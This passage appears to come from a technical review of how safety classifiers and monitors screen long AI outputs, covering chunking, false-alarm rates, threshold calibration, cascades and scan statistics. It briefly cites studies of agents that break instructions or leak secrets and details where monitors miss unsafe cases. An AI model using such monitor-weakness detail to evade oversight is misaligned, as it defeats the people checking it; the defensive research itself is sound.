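Chen and colleagues measured this growth directly with their Chunked Detection method, which runs a guard on each chunk and applies the OR rule. The table shows the average false-alarm rate of six guards on the harmless texts from the main benchmark, with the number of chunks in brackets. More of these texts are used to test guards on prompts than on responses, so the rates apply to inputs at least as much as to outputs.

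| Words in the text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 | 30.8% (16) | 24.9% (8) | 20.8% (4) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 35.2% (32) | 27.8% (16) | 22.2% (8) |
| 16,384 | 64.2% (256) | 48.9% (128) | 39.1% (64) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 57.7% (256) | 45.4% (128) | 34.9% (64) |

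Without chunking, the same six guards flagged about 16% of harmless texts at 32,768 words. Splitting the texts into 256-word chunks nearly triples that rate, and 64-word chunks raise it to three quarters. Smaller chunks raise the rate even when the number of chunks stays the same. At 64 chunks per text, it is 34.9% with 512-word chunks and 44.3% with 64-word chunks, even though the texts with 64-word chunks are only an eighth as long. The guards evidently make more mistakes per chunk, relative to its length, when they process less text at once.

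These rates are high, but far below what the formula predicts for a fixed p. If every 256-word chunk independently had a 14.2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be 46% for four chunks and almost 100% for 128, whereas the guards' actual rates were 20.8% and 45.4%.

Most of the gap comes from how the texts were built. A 256-word text in this benchmark contains a safe sample from a guard benchmark, and some guard benchmarks collect harmless requests that sound dangerous, so 14.2% is the rate for a difficult chunk. Nearly all the other chunks in a longer text are screened Wikipedia filler. If one chunk has a 14.2% chance of being flagged and the other 127 each have a lower chance q, then q needs to be only 0.36% to produce the 45.4%.

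A single rate for filler doesn't fit the whole table either. The same calculation gives 2.6% per filler chunk for texts of four chunks, 1.1% for 16 and 0.5% for 64. We would expect this decline if the mistakes cluster. Half of the texts use filler on a subject close to the sample's, so a guard that wrongly flags one chunk will probably wrongly flag several, and only the first mistake changes the verdict.

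Differences between guards similarly lower the average share of texts flagged. On unchunked 256-word texts, the six guards' false-alarm rates ran from 7.9% for LlamaGuard3 and NemotronGuardV2 to 32.8% for PolyGuard. Suppose one guard flags 2% of filler chunks and another flags none. Over 127 independent chunks, the first would flag 92% of texts and the second none, for an average of 46%. Two guards that each flagged 1% of chunks would have the same average rate per chunk, but would flag 72% of texts. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because even a fixed rate of 7.9% per chunk would make a flag nearly certain over 128 chunks.

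The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which nobody has screened, will probably be higher than 0.36%. The model card for opus-research's *Opus Moderation 2*, a small classifier for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), gives an idea of how high it can be. The developers first reported 99% recall on 200 jailbreak prompts, with no harmless prompts in the test. They later added 400 legitimate long prompts from the same forums, and the classifier flagged 49.5% of them. The card says that under the OR rule a document of 85 windows would be blocked "essentially always". That prediction assumes false alarms are independent across windows, but at such a high rate, even a good deal of clustering would make little practical difference.

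### What the extra false alarms buy

Chunking recovers most of the harmful texts that guards otherwise miss. On texts of 32,768 words, the six guards' mean F1 rose from 40.2 without chunking to 78.1 with 256-word chunks, not far below their 82.7 on unchunked 256-word texts. The other three chunk sizes gave F1 scores between 76 and 78. The F1 of 78.1 and the false-alarm rate together imply that recall rose from 29% to roughly 85%.

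Chunking made the guards better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, but it also made them much more likely to flag any text. Lowering the threshold would have only the second effect, though it too would raise both recall and false alarms. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, the average rates imply that the mean scores for harmful and harmless texts were about 0.4 standard deviations apart before chunking and 1.2 afterwards.

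Chen and colleagues then varied the chunk size by text length, using a lookup table like the one for attention-head sharpening. Each entry holds the chunk size that gave the highest F1 on 70% of the samples, or no chunking if that did best. The system splits a text only if the guard first classifies it as safe. On the remaining 30% of samples, mean F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 and the false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. Routing added little to the gain from chunking. Across five test sets, the best single chunk size raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and full routing raised it to 83.6.

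The gains varied widely between guards. NemotronGuardV2 and NemotronGuardV3 each gained 40 points on average over the five sets, LlamaGuard3 gained 26 and YuFeng-XGuard 23. Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 and PolyGuard lost 0.1. Those two already had F1 scores of about 80 on the main benchmark, so chunking had less room to improve them. Two of the five sets contain only attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. All six guards reached 100% on one of those two sets, but that result doesn't measure false alarms on harmless texts.

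The other two sets contain padded model responses and are the closest match to long outputs. On one, the false-alarm rate rose from 26.3% to 31.5%. On the other, it went from 24.9% to 23.7%, a change within the margin of error, while F1 rose from 53.6 to 76.0. As with sharpening, fewer unreadable answers about harmless texts probably offset the new mistakes.

The method also takes more compute. Compared with a single reading, the guard processed 1.4 times as many tokens at 256 words, twice as many at 1,024, and 2.9 times as many at 4,096 and above. These totals include the first reading, and each chunk needs its own copy of the guard's instructions.

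### How rare harm changes the target

F1 makes this trade look better than it would in most services, because 58% of the texts in the main benchmark are harmful. Precision depends on the base rate π (the fraction of all texts that are harmful), the recall r and the false-alarm rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service produces 100,000 long texts, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 80 of those.

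| False-alarm rate | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.4% | 45,355 | 80 | 0.2% |
| 12.0% | 11,988 | 80 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 80 | 62% |

Raising recall to 100% in the third row would increase precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a twentieth of its value instead would increase precision to 62%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be about equal to the base rate times the recall, which is 0.08% here. With 128 independent chunks per text, the classifier can then wrongly flag only about one in 160,000 harmless chunks.

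Published precision figures often come from test sets where harm is much more common than in deployment. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break their instructions, reports that a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate has 60% precision at what it describes as realistic base rates. That figure is based on the test set, where 8.1% of trajectories are rogue. If one trajectory in a thousand were rogue, the same judge's precision would be 1.7%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms fell on safe trajectories in four combinations of benchmark dataset and monitor. The false and true alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have removed many of both.

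### Stricter thresholds

The most direct correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the false-alarm rate allowed for the whole text by the number of segments. Allowing 1% for a text split into 128 chunks gives 0.0078% per chunk. The rate for the whole text then can't exceed 1%, however the mistakes are related, because it is at most the per-chunk rate times the number of chunks. If the mistakes cluster, though, the correction is stricter than necessary, and the classifier misses more harmful texts.

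The loss in recall depends on how far the scores of harmful chunks are from those of harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless chunks follow a normal distribution, and the scores of harmful chunks follow another with the same standard deviation and a mean 4 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that each text contains one harmful chunk, and that texts get longer while the chunk size stays fixed.

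| Chunks in the text | Rate allowed per chunk | Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean | Harmful chunks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 128 | 0.0079% | 3.78 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 4.26 | 40% |

Recall falls with length even though judging each chunk alone prevents dilution. The loss is gradual because a text 100 times longer needs a threshold less than twice as high. Overlapping windows need a different correction because neighbouring windows share most of their words, so their scores rise and fall together.

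Guards that return only a verdict have no threshold to raise. Even when a guard has one, raising it may not reduce false alarms much. When opus-research raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of harmless long prompts flagged fell only from 49.5% to 42.8%.

### Calibrating on whole harmless texts

An operator can avoid assuming that errors are independent across segments by calibrating on the pooled score. The operator runs the whole procedure on harmless long texts, records the highest segment score in each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these maxima exceed it. The maxima already reflect any clustering of errors. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes this method alongside the Bonferroni correction.

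*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) adds a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. In the simpler version, the operator runs the monitor on harmless calibration texts and chooses the most sensitive threshold at which (flagged texts + 1) / (total texts + 1) is no more than the target rate. With 999 texts and a target of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. The false-alarm rate on new harmless texts then stays at or below 1% on average, provided they resemble the calibration texts. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence, rather than only on average.

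In tests, the method kept the false-alarm rate within its target both on conversations scored turn by turn with Llama Guard and on single responses scored token by token with a monitor trained for that purpose. Recall was close to 100% with the token-level monitor but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, so calibration limits false alarms but doesn't make up for a weak scoring model.

Certifying a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. Gao shows that certifying a rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and the same formula gives 299 cases for 1%. If an operator calibrates single chunks at 0.0079% instead, the formula gives about 38,000 independent chunks, which is about as many as 299 texts of 128 chunks contain. Calibrating on whole texts therefore needs no more data than calibrating on single chunks, and it doesn't require the chunks within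 a text to be independent.

The threshold should also depend on length, because the highest of 128 scores tends to exceed the highest of four. With one threshold for all lengths, most false alarms fall on long texts, and the threshold is stricter than necessary for short ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines a similar problem in another field, the detection of AI-generated text. With a threshold set to give 5% false alarms at 200 tokens, one detector's false alarm rate on 10-token texts was 29% and another's was 1%. Separate thresholds for each length kept the average rate at 5.0% in all 18 combinations tested.

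Calibration often fails when conditions change. Raghav set a threshold on the probe's training episodes that should have flagged about 5% of harmless episodes, but it flagged 29% of new ones. In Gao's tests on agents exposed to malicious instructions, two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. *CURA* (2026), which predicts when computer-using agents will fail at a task, reports that the false-alarm rate tripled under new conditions. Operators therefore need to calibrate on recent harmless texts from their own service and recalibrate when the traffic or the model changes.

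Even a correctly set threshold can miss most unsafe cases. When Raghav chose one on the test episodes themselves, so that 5% of harmless episodes raised an alarm, the probe caught 26% of the episodes in which the agent leaked the secret. At a looser threshold, set for 5% false alarms per call, it had caught 82% of the leaking calls. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

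### Requiring more than one flag

A more lenient rule flags the text only if at least two chunks are flagged. With p = 0.1% and 128 independent chunks, this cuts the text's false-alarm rate from 12.0% to 0.75%. Each chunk can have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12% while the text's rate stays within 1%, which is about 15 times the per-chunk rate the OR rule allows.

The two-flag rule misses any harmful span that fits inside one chunk, unless a harmless chunk is also flagged. It would fail on the chemistry report, where the span fills exactly one chunk. The rule suits token scores better, because an 80-word span has about 100 tokens. But neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard requires, are much weaker evidence than two independent flags. The rule is also weaker for chunks when false alarms cluster in the same text, since a harmless report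 on nerve agents may well trigger several flags.

### Sending flagged texts to a second classifier

False alarms matter less if a flag only triggers a second check. In a two-stage cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every text and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which needs more compute and decides whether to block them. The first stage can then use a low threshold and catch most harmful texts. Its many false alarms use extra compute but don't interrupt users.

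Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems to protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier system, the screening classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attack attempts, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Together with a newer model and other efficiency improvements, this reduced computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier needed. Screening accounted for 77% of that computation because it ran on all traffic.

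The final system replaced the screening model with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system added 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the second classifier's and compared the sum with a threshold. It flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges passed. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, since nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The final system's clearest gains are in compute, which fell to about a fortieth of the single classifier's, and in resistance to attack, since testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. *PGuard* (2026)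 describes a similar arrangement, in which a token-level classifier scores all traffic and a slower reasoning guard examines what it flags.

A second classifier helps only if it adds information. Raghav raised an alarm only when both the probe and a text classifier reading the same input flagged an episode, with false alarms limited to one in 20 harmless episodes. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. At such strict thresholds, the text classifiers alone missed most leaks, so requiring agreement discarded correct alarms. Cunningham and colleagues had more success averaging the two scores, which lets a confident score from one classifier outweigh a doubtful one from the other. They also found that scores from two external classifiers agreed more closely than scores from the probe and the external classifier.

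If an output ten times as long gave the cascade's probe ten independent chances to escalate, the share of traffic reaching the second classifier would rise from 5.5% to 43%. The second classifier in this system also reads the whole exchange, so the surrounding text could again dilute a short harmful span that the probe caught. Cunningham and colleagues limited their comparison of classifiers on recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens and don't report how recall changes with length. An operator could send only the flagged passage and some surrounding text, but the second classifier would then lose the rest of the context.

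False alarms also affect a larger share of sessions than of single exchanges. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, independent false alarms would affect 5% of sessions that last about 103 exchanges. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards, which pass some queries to a less capable model, triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The two systems' rates aren't directly comparable because they cover different subjects.

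Reducing the classifier's mistakes on each piece helps more than any pooling rule or threshold, because p enters the formula at every segment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that launched with a deliberately wide margin and blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic then rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing.

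## What window length best finds a short harmful passage?

Shorter pieces limit dilution but add chances for a false alarm, so an intermediate length should work best. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in other settings, such as finding a disease outbreak on a map or a faulty patch in a telescope's signal, which also involve finding a short raised stretch in a long noisy record. In their theory, the best window is about as long as the harmful span, and a window twice or half that length loses less than a third of the signal. However, the theory relies on assumptions about scores that don't hold for real text.

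### A raised stretch in a noisy sequence

*Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) describes the standard model, which is a sequence of n scores. In a harmless text, the scores are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful text, k consecutive scores are each raised by m. If m is 1, harmful tokens score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones on average, so the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

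A text of 8,192 tokens with a 64-token harmful span is 0.8% harmful. How large must m be for a test to catch 90% of such texts while flagging 1% of harmless ones?

The overall mean does badly. The sum of all n scores divided by √n has standard deviation 1 and exceeds 2.33 in 1% of harmless texts. The harmful span adds m·k to the sum, which raises this statistic by m·k/√n, or 0.707m. For 90% recall, the increase must be 3.61, which is 1.28 above the threshold, so m must be 5.1.

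The threshold for the largest single score has to be much higher, because any of 8,192 harmless tokens could exceed it. A standard normal score exceeds t with probability roughly exp(−t²/2), so the largest of n scores tends to be near √(2 log n), the value of t at which n·exp(−t²/2) equals 1 (using natural logarithms). For n = 8,192 this is 4.25, and keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 4.71. With m at 2.9, each harmful token has only a 3.5% chance of exceeding that threshold, but the chance that at least one of the 64 does is 90%.

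A sliding window of 64 tokens does far better. Dividing the sum in each window by √64 again gives a standard deviation of 1, and the window that matches the span has a signal of m·k/√k = m·√k = 8m. With 8,129 window positions, the Bonferroni correction again puts the threshold at 4.71. The signal has to reach 5.99, so m needs to be only 0.75.

| Test | Signal | Threshold | m needed | AUROC for single tokens at that m |
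|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | m·k/√n | 2.33 | 5.1 | 0.9998 |
| Largest single score | m, with k chances | 4.71 | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| Best window of length k | m·√k | 4.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The last column shows how well the classifier must separate single harmful tokens from single harmless ones. The matched window works with a mediocre token classifier, while the mean requires a nearly perfect one. The gap widens as the text gets longer. In a text 100 times as long, m must be 51 for the mean but only 0.86 for the window, because the window's threshold grows with the square root of a logarithm.

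### The cost of a wrong window length

A window of w tokens has a signal of m times the number of those tokens that fall in the harmful span, divided by √w. A window longer than the k-token span can contain all of it, which gives a signal of m·k/√w, or √(k/w) times the signal of a window that matches the span exactly. A shorter window that lies wholly inside the span has a signal of m·√w, or √(w/k) times the matched window's signal.

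| Window length, for a 64-token span | Share of the matched signal |
|---|---|
| 16 | 50% |
| 32 | 71% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 128 | 71% |
| 256 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 25% |
| 8,192 (the whole text) | 9% |

These factors are symmetric, but in practice a window that is too short loses less sensitivity than they suggest, because several short windows fit inside the span and any one of them can raise the flag. Four separate 16-token windows fit inside a 64-token span, which lowers the required m from the 1.5 given by the factor alone to about 1.1. For single tokens, the required m falls from 6 to 2.9. Longer windows also benefit somewhat, because the scores of heavily overlapping windows are correlated and the Bonferroni threshold is therefore stricter than they need.

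Detection depends on where the windows fall as well as on their length. Suppose the operator cuts the text into 128 chunks of 64 tokens, which lowers the threshold to 3.78. If the span fills one chunk exactly, m needs to be only 0.63, less than the sliding window requires. If a border cuts the span in half, each chunk holds 32 of its tokens and m must be 1.06. Windows that overlap by half avoid most of this loss. There are 255 windows, one of them always contains at least 48 tokens of the span, and the required m stays between 0.65 and 0.87. The sliding window requires a similar m but uses 32 times as many windows.

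### Searching several lengths at once

An operator seldom knows how long the next harmful passage will be, since dangerous instructions may take a sentence or a page. A multiscale scan, which tries windows of several lengths, can address this, but the extra windows may cause more false alarms.

Windows of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens keep at least 71% of the matched signal for any span between 8 and 2,048 tokens. Sliding all four along the text gives 31,412 windows, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 4.71 to 4.98. For the 64-token span, the three unnecessary lengths raise the required m by about 4%, from 0.75 to 0.78, whereas using a single length that is wrong by a factor of four can lose half the signal.

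The full scan statistic takes the largest standardised sum over every window of every length, which here means 33.6 million windows. Using one threshold for all of them puts long windows at a disadvantage. As *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021) explains, a text of n tokens contains only about n/w non-overlapping windows of length w, so in harmless text the largest standardised sum among them is about √(2 log(n/w)). In the example, this is 4.2 for single tokens and 2.0 for 1,024-token windows. A common threshold has to be high enough for the shortest windows, so it sits at a level that noise in long windows almost never reaches.

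The usual correction subtracts a penalty from each window's score before taking the maximum. *Multiscale Testing of Qualitative Hypotheses* (Dümbgen and Spokoiny, 2001) introduced the penalty √(2 log(1/r)), where r is the window's share of the whole record. In sequences of practical length, this penalty favors long windows too much at the expense of short ones. Walther and Perry compared it with their own method, the Bonferroni scan, and with a version adapted from work by Sharpnack and Arias-Castro that penalizes long windows somewhat more. The table shows the m that each method needs for 80% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, converted from their simulation results for n = 10,000.

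| Length of raised stretch | One threshold for all lengths | Dümbgen–Spokoiny penalty | Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty | Bonferroni scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.37 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 5.72 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For a passage of about 100 tokens, the choice of penalty changes the required m by roughly 10%. Including a window of about the right length matters much more. The penalties are worthwhile mainly when harmful passages may be as long as a tenth of the text.

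The Bonferroni scan is the easiest of these to build, because it needs no simulation when the noise distribution is known. It uses only windows whose ends fall on a grid, which gets coarser as the windows get longer. It groups the windows by length, with each group after the first covering a factor of two. The groups get shares of the permitted false-alarm rate in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each share is divided by the number of windows in the group. For 8,192 tokens and a 1% false-alarm rate, the scan uses about 76,000 windows, with thresholds from 5.31 for windows shorter than 16 tokens to 4.19 for those of 1,024 or more. A 64-token span needs an m of at most about 0.84, compared with 0.75 for someone who knew its length in advance.

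The theory's search takes almost no computation, but only when token scores already exist, as they do with a token-level probe. Once a program has stored the running total of the scores, it can get the sum over any window with a single subtraction, and the number of windows in the thinned set grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. A guard model has to read every window separately, so half-overlapping windows of four lengths would make it read each token about eight times.

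### What the optimality theorems prove

Several theorems say that no other test could do much better than a well-calibrated scan, but each holds only under particular conditions.

Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo (2005), in *Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods*, looked for the signal strength below which no method can find an object, such as a line segment, in noisy data. For a stretch of length k raised by m in a sequence of length n, their result means that with a plain scan and a single threshold, the chances of a miss and of a false alarm both approach zero as n grows if m·√k is at least √((2 + ε) log n), for any fixed ε above zero.

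Size-dependent thresholds improve on that by replacing log n with log(n/k). Dümbgen and Spokoiny proved their version for smooth curves observed in continuous noise. In a review, Walther gives the corresponding result for raised stretches in a sequence, where the cutoff is m·√k = √(2 log(n/k)) for spans that take up a vanishing share of the text. Slightly above the cutoff, the penalised scan finds the span with probability approaching 1. Slightly below it, no test can be relied on in the worst case to detect the span at a rate above its false-alarm rate, even if k is known. The plain scan reaches this cutoff only for the shortest spans.

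Walther (2010), in *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no labels at random points on a map, where the task is to find a rectangle with an unusually high rate of "yes". The scan uses a likelihood ratio that Martin Kulldorff derived in 1997, which compares the rates inside a window, outside it and overall. The theorem gives a sharp cutoff for small clusters. For large ones, it shows that the scan succeeds whenever any test could, even one given the cluster's location.

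A guard without scores produces labels of this kind. Suppose it flags 6 of 128 chunks. If four of the flags fall within five neighbouring chunks, the square root of twice Kulldorff's log-likelihood ratio for that window is 4.8, which can be read roughly as a standardised score. If the six flags are far apart, the best window contains only one flag and the value is 2.5. The OR rule treats these two texts alike, so an operator who can't raise the guard's threshold could still use the positions of its flags. This would not help detect a span that fits inside one chunk.

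Sharpnack and Arias-Castro (2014) show in *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* that a scan with size-dependent thresholds has the same limiting power as one given the true length, provided the raised stretch is much longer than log n and much shorter than the whole record. In their simulations on 256-by-256-pixel images, however, that scan was only marginally better than the plain one, and the theoretical thresholds were too strict. They recommend setting thresholds by simulation.

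Limits of this kind are a poor guide at realistic lengths. For the 64-token span in 8,192 tokens, the cutoff corresponds to an m of 0.39, about half the 0.75 needed for 90% recall at 1% false alarms. Walther and Perry also proved that, for very short stretches, the plain scan keeps its guarantee when any constant is added to its thresholds, even 100 standard deviations, which would make the test useless in practice. Their simulations at n = 10,000 and at one million are better evidence for choosing a window.

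### When the harm is scattered

Windows help because the harmful tokens are next to each other. If 64 harmful tokens are spread evenly across an 8,192-token output, one token in 128 is harmful, so a 64-token window contains at most one and has almost no signal. Detection using the mean still requires an m of 5.1, and detection using the largest single score still requires 2.9.

Counting high scores works somewhat better than taking the maximum. In harmless text, about 11 of the 8,192 scores exceed 3, and 1% of harmless texts have 20 or more such scores. Flagging texts with at least 20 reaches 90% recall when m is about 2.3, whether the harmful tokens are scattered or together. That value of m is three times the one required when using the window to find a contiguous span.

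Higher criticism is a more flexible form of counting that tries many cutoffs. It first turns each score into a p-value, the fraction of harmless reference scores that are at least as high. If N is the number of segments and N_α the number with p-values below α, it computes

(N_α − N·α) / √(N·α·(1 − α))

and takes the largest value over a range of α. Suppose 6 of 128 chunks have p-values just below 0.01. About 1.3 would do so by chance, so the formula gives 4.2. None of the six is suspicious enough for the OR rule with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.00008.

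Non-parametric subset scans combine this count with a search for the group of items that gives the highest value. They suit neural activations because they assume little about how the scores are distributed. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied one such scan, DeepScan, to two older language models, BERT and OPT. They ran 800 short statements about cities through each model, 10% of them false, and converted every activation into a p-value using a reference set of true statements. DeepScan then searched for the combination of statements and activations that looked least like the reference set. It sorts candidates by their share of low p-values to avoid trying every subset, but it may miss the best one.

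On OPT's 20th layer, one version of the scan found 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics found 74%, with a precision of 33%. The scan's result is respectable because it used no statements labelled as false. On BERT, both the scan and the classifier had a precision close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

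DeepScan is not yet close to being a filter for long outputs. Its main test concerned factual errors rather than harm, and the model processed each statement separately. Every batch contained false statements, so the results don't show how often the scan would flag a batch that had none. A search like this always finds a group that looks least normal, so an operator would have to calibrate the group's score on harmless texts before flagging anything.

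### Correlated scores

The raised-interval model assumes that the noise in one token's score is independent of the noise in the next. This is unlikely for a language model's token scores, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context. Suppose the correlation between two scores is 0.8 for adjacent tokens, 0.64 for tokens two apart, and so on. The sum of 64 scores then has a standard deviation of 23 instead of 8, because correlated errors cancel less. If the threshold stays at the same number of standard deviations, the matched window requires an m of about 2.2. That is still lower than the m required when using the largest single score, but most of the window's advantage is gone.

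Ignoring the correlation has a worse effect on the false-alarm rate. A threshold of 4.71, calculated by assuming independence, is only 1.6 true standard deviations above the mean. About 5% of harmless windows exceed it, and nearly every harmless text contains at least one such window.

Permutation tests, a common way to calibrate scans, fail for the same reason. They shuffle the scores many times and record how high the best window scores by chance. Walther and Perry note that this is valid only if the order of the scores carries no information in harmless data. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so the threshold is too low. Sharpnack and Arias-Castro suggest that their results could be extended to short-range correlation, but they did not attempt it.

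Block resampling preserves the correlation between nearby scores. The operator cuts the score sequences of harmless texts into blocks of, say, 512 tokens and joins randomly chosen blocks into artificial texts. The operator then runs the scan on each artificial text and sets the threshold so that 1% of these texts exceed it. Blocks must be much longer than both the longest window and the distance over which scores stay correlated, or the joins distort the result. Even then, mixing blocks from different texts breaks up subjects that run through a whole document, so the method can underestimate how strongly false alarms cluster.

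Calibrating on whole harmless texts avoids this problem, and a multiscale scan can have a separate threshold for each length. With four lengths and a 1% target, the simplest choice is to allow 0.25% at each length. Certifying a rate that low takes about 1,200 harmless texts, by the same formula that gives 299 for 1%. The blocked scan, which Walther introduced in the 2010 paper, comes closer to using the full 1%. It sets a threshold for each group of lengths, then loosens them all together until the whole scan reaches the permitted rate. Running the same procedure on real harmless texts instead of shuffled ones would account for correlation within and between lengths.

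### Unequal noise and harmless peaks

In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the points where authorship changed in documents written partly by people and partly by language models. They scored each sentence for signs of machine authorship, and short sentences gave much less reliable scores than long ones. Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance located the boundaries better in theory, and they proved that no method could improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor. A window made up of sentences should therefore count a 40-word sentence for more than a 5-word one. Their condition for finding the boundaries is that the squared difference in average scores, multiplied by the length of the shortest passage, must exceed the noise variance times a logarithm of the text's length. Up to a constant,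 this is the same as the raised-interval cutoff, but for a problem where the data is real text.

Skewed noise is another reason to avoid very short windows. Walther and Perry repeated their simulations with Poisson counts, which occasionally take very high values. With the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty and n = 10,000, a single raised score had to rise 44% more to be found than with normal noise, but a stretch of 100 raised scores needed the same rise under both. Averaging over a longer window smooths out extreme scores.

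Averaging scores over a window doesn't remove a consistent mistake. In the model, scores for harmless text vary only randomly around a constant level, but real harmless texts also contain passages that score high, such as a quoted threat or a page on the history of gas attacks. If a classifier gives a 64-token quotation the same scores as 64 tokens of working instructions, no window length can separate them. The best length is then the one at which harmful passages differ most from these harmless peaks. If the harmless peaks are mostly single phrases, longer windows will help, but if they are mostly whole sections, longer windows may make things worse. Finding out which is true requires measuring scores on harmless texts from the service itself.

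Scans can correct for a subject that raises the scores of a whole text. When the normal level is unknown, Walther and Perry compare the mean inside each window with the mean of the entire sequence. In the harmless report on chemical weapons treaties, this would remove the slight increase in every chunk's score. But a text that is harmful throughout has no stretch that stands out, so an operator who uses this correction also needs to test the overall level.

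When a text moves between subjects, the normal level of its token scores can drift. Rakib, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics*, handle drift in radio-telescope data by fitting smooth curves inside and outside each window and measuring how much better they fit than a single curve for the whole signal. For simple curves, the computation grows with the signal length times the maximum window length. The method could also be applied to token scores, but a curve flexible enough to follow changes of subject might also follow a long harmful passage and hide it.

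### Windows read by a guard model

The square-root rules come from adding up separate scores, so they best fit a linear probe, whose score for a window can be the sum of its token scores. Even with a linear probe, each token's activations reflect the preceding text, so scores may rise only once the meaning is clear, or stay high after the harmful passage ends. The length to match is therefore that of the stretch with raised scores, which may be longer or shorter than the passage a person would mark. An uneven rise matters little, because the theory still applies with m as the average rise over the stretch.

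A guard model that returns one verdict per window doesn't sum scores across the window, so doubling the length doesn't predictably cut its signal by a factor of √2. The extra context may even improve its judgement. In the chunking test by Chen and colleagues, mean F1 on the longest texts barely changed between 64-word and 512-word chunks. Under the raised-interval model, a window eight times too long loses 65% of its signal, so a peak at one length would have fit that model better. Their harmful samples varied in length, which would flatten any peak, and offsetting changes in recall and false alarms can leave F1 unchanged. Still, the result suggests that chunk length matters less for guards than the theory implies, at least between 64 and 512 words.

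None of these papers on scan theory tests a safety classifier, and neither DeepScan nor the authorship study measures recall on harmful passages at a fixed false-alarm rate. A simple experiment with a probe could do this by placing harmful spans of known length in harmless texts, calibrating the threshold for each window length on other harmless texts, and plotting recall against window length for each span length. If the theory holds, each curve should peak near the length of its span. At four times that length, the signal should fall by about half, which does not mean that recall would also halve.

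## Can a classifier learn to find harmful passages from whole-text labels alone?

A classifier that scores short segments must tell harmful ones from harmless ones, but most safety datasets only label whole responses as safe or unsafe. The simplest way to get sentence labels for training is to give every sentence its response's label.

In the chemistry report, this labels all 400 sentences harmful when only four are, so 99% of the labels are wrong. If the training set also has a harmless report of equal length for every harmful one, 49.5% of its labels are wrong. All the errors are harmless sentences labeled harmful, because every sentence in a harmless report is harmless.

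One-sided errors do less damage than you might expect from that figure. Suppose ordinary sentences about chemistry are equally common in harmful and harmless reports. The copied labels then mark such sentences harmful 49.7% of the time (396 out of 796), but they mark instructions for making gas harmful every time. A classifier that learned these rates would still rank the instructions highest. It would do much worse if nine in ten chemistry reports in the training set were harmful, because the copied labels would then mark ordinary chemistry sentences harmful 90% of the time. The classifier would mostly learn to treat any sentence about chemistry as harmful.

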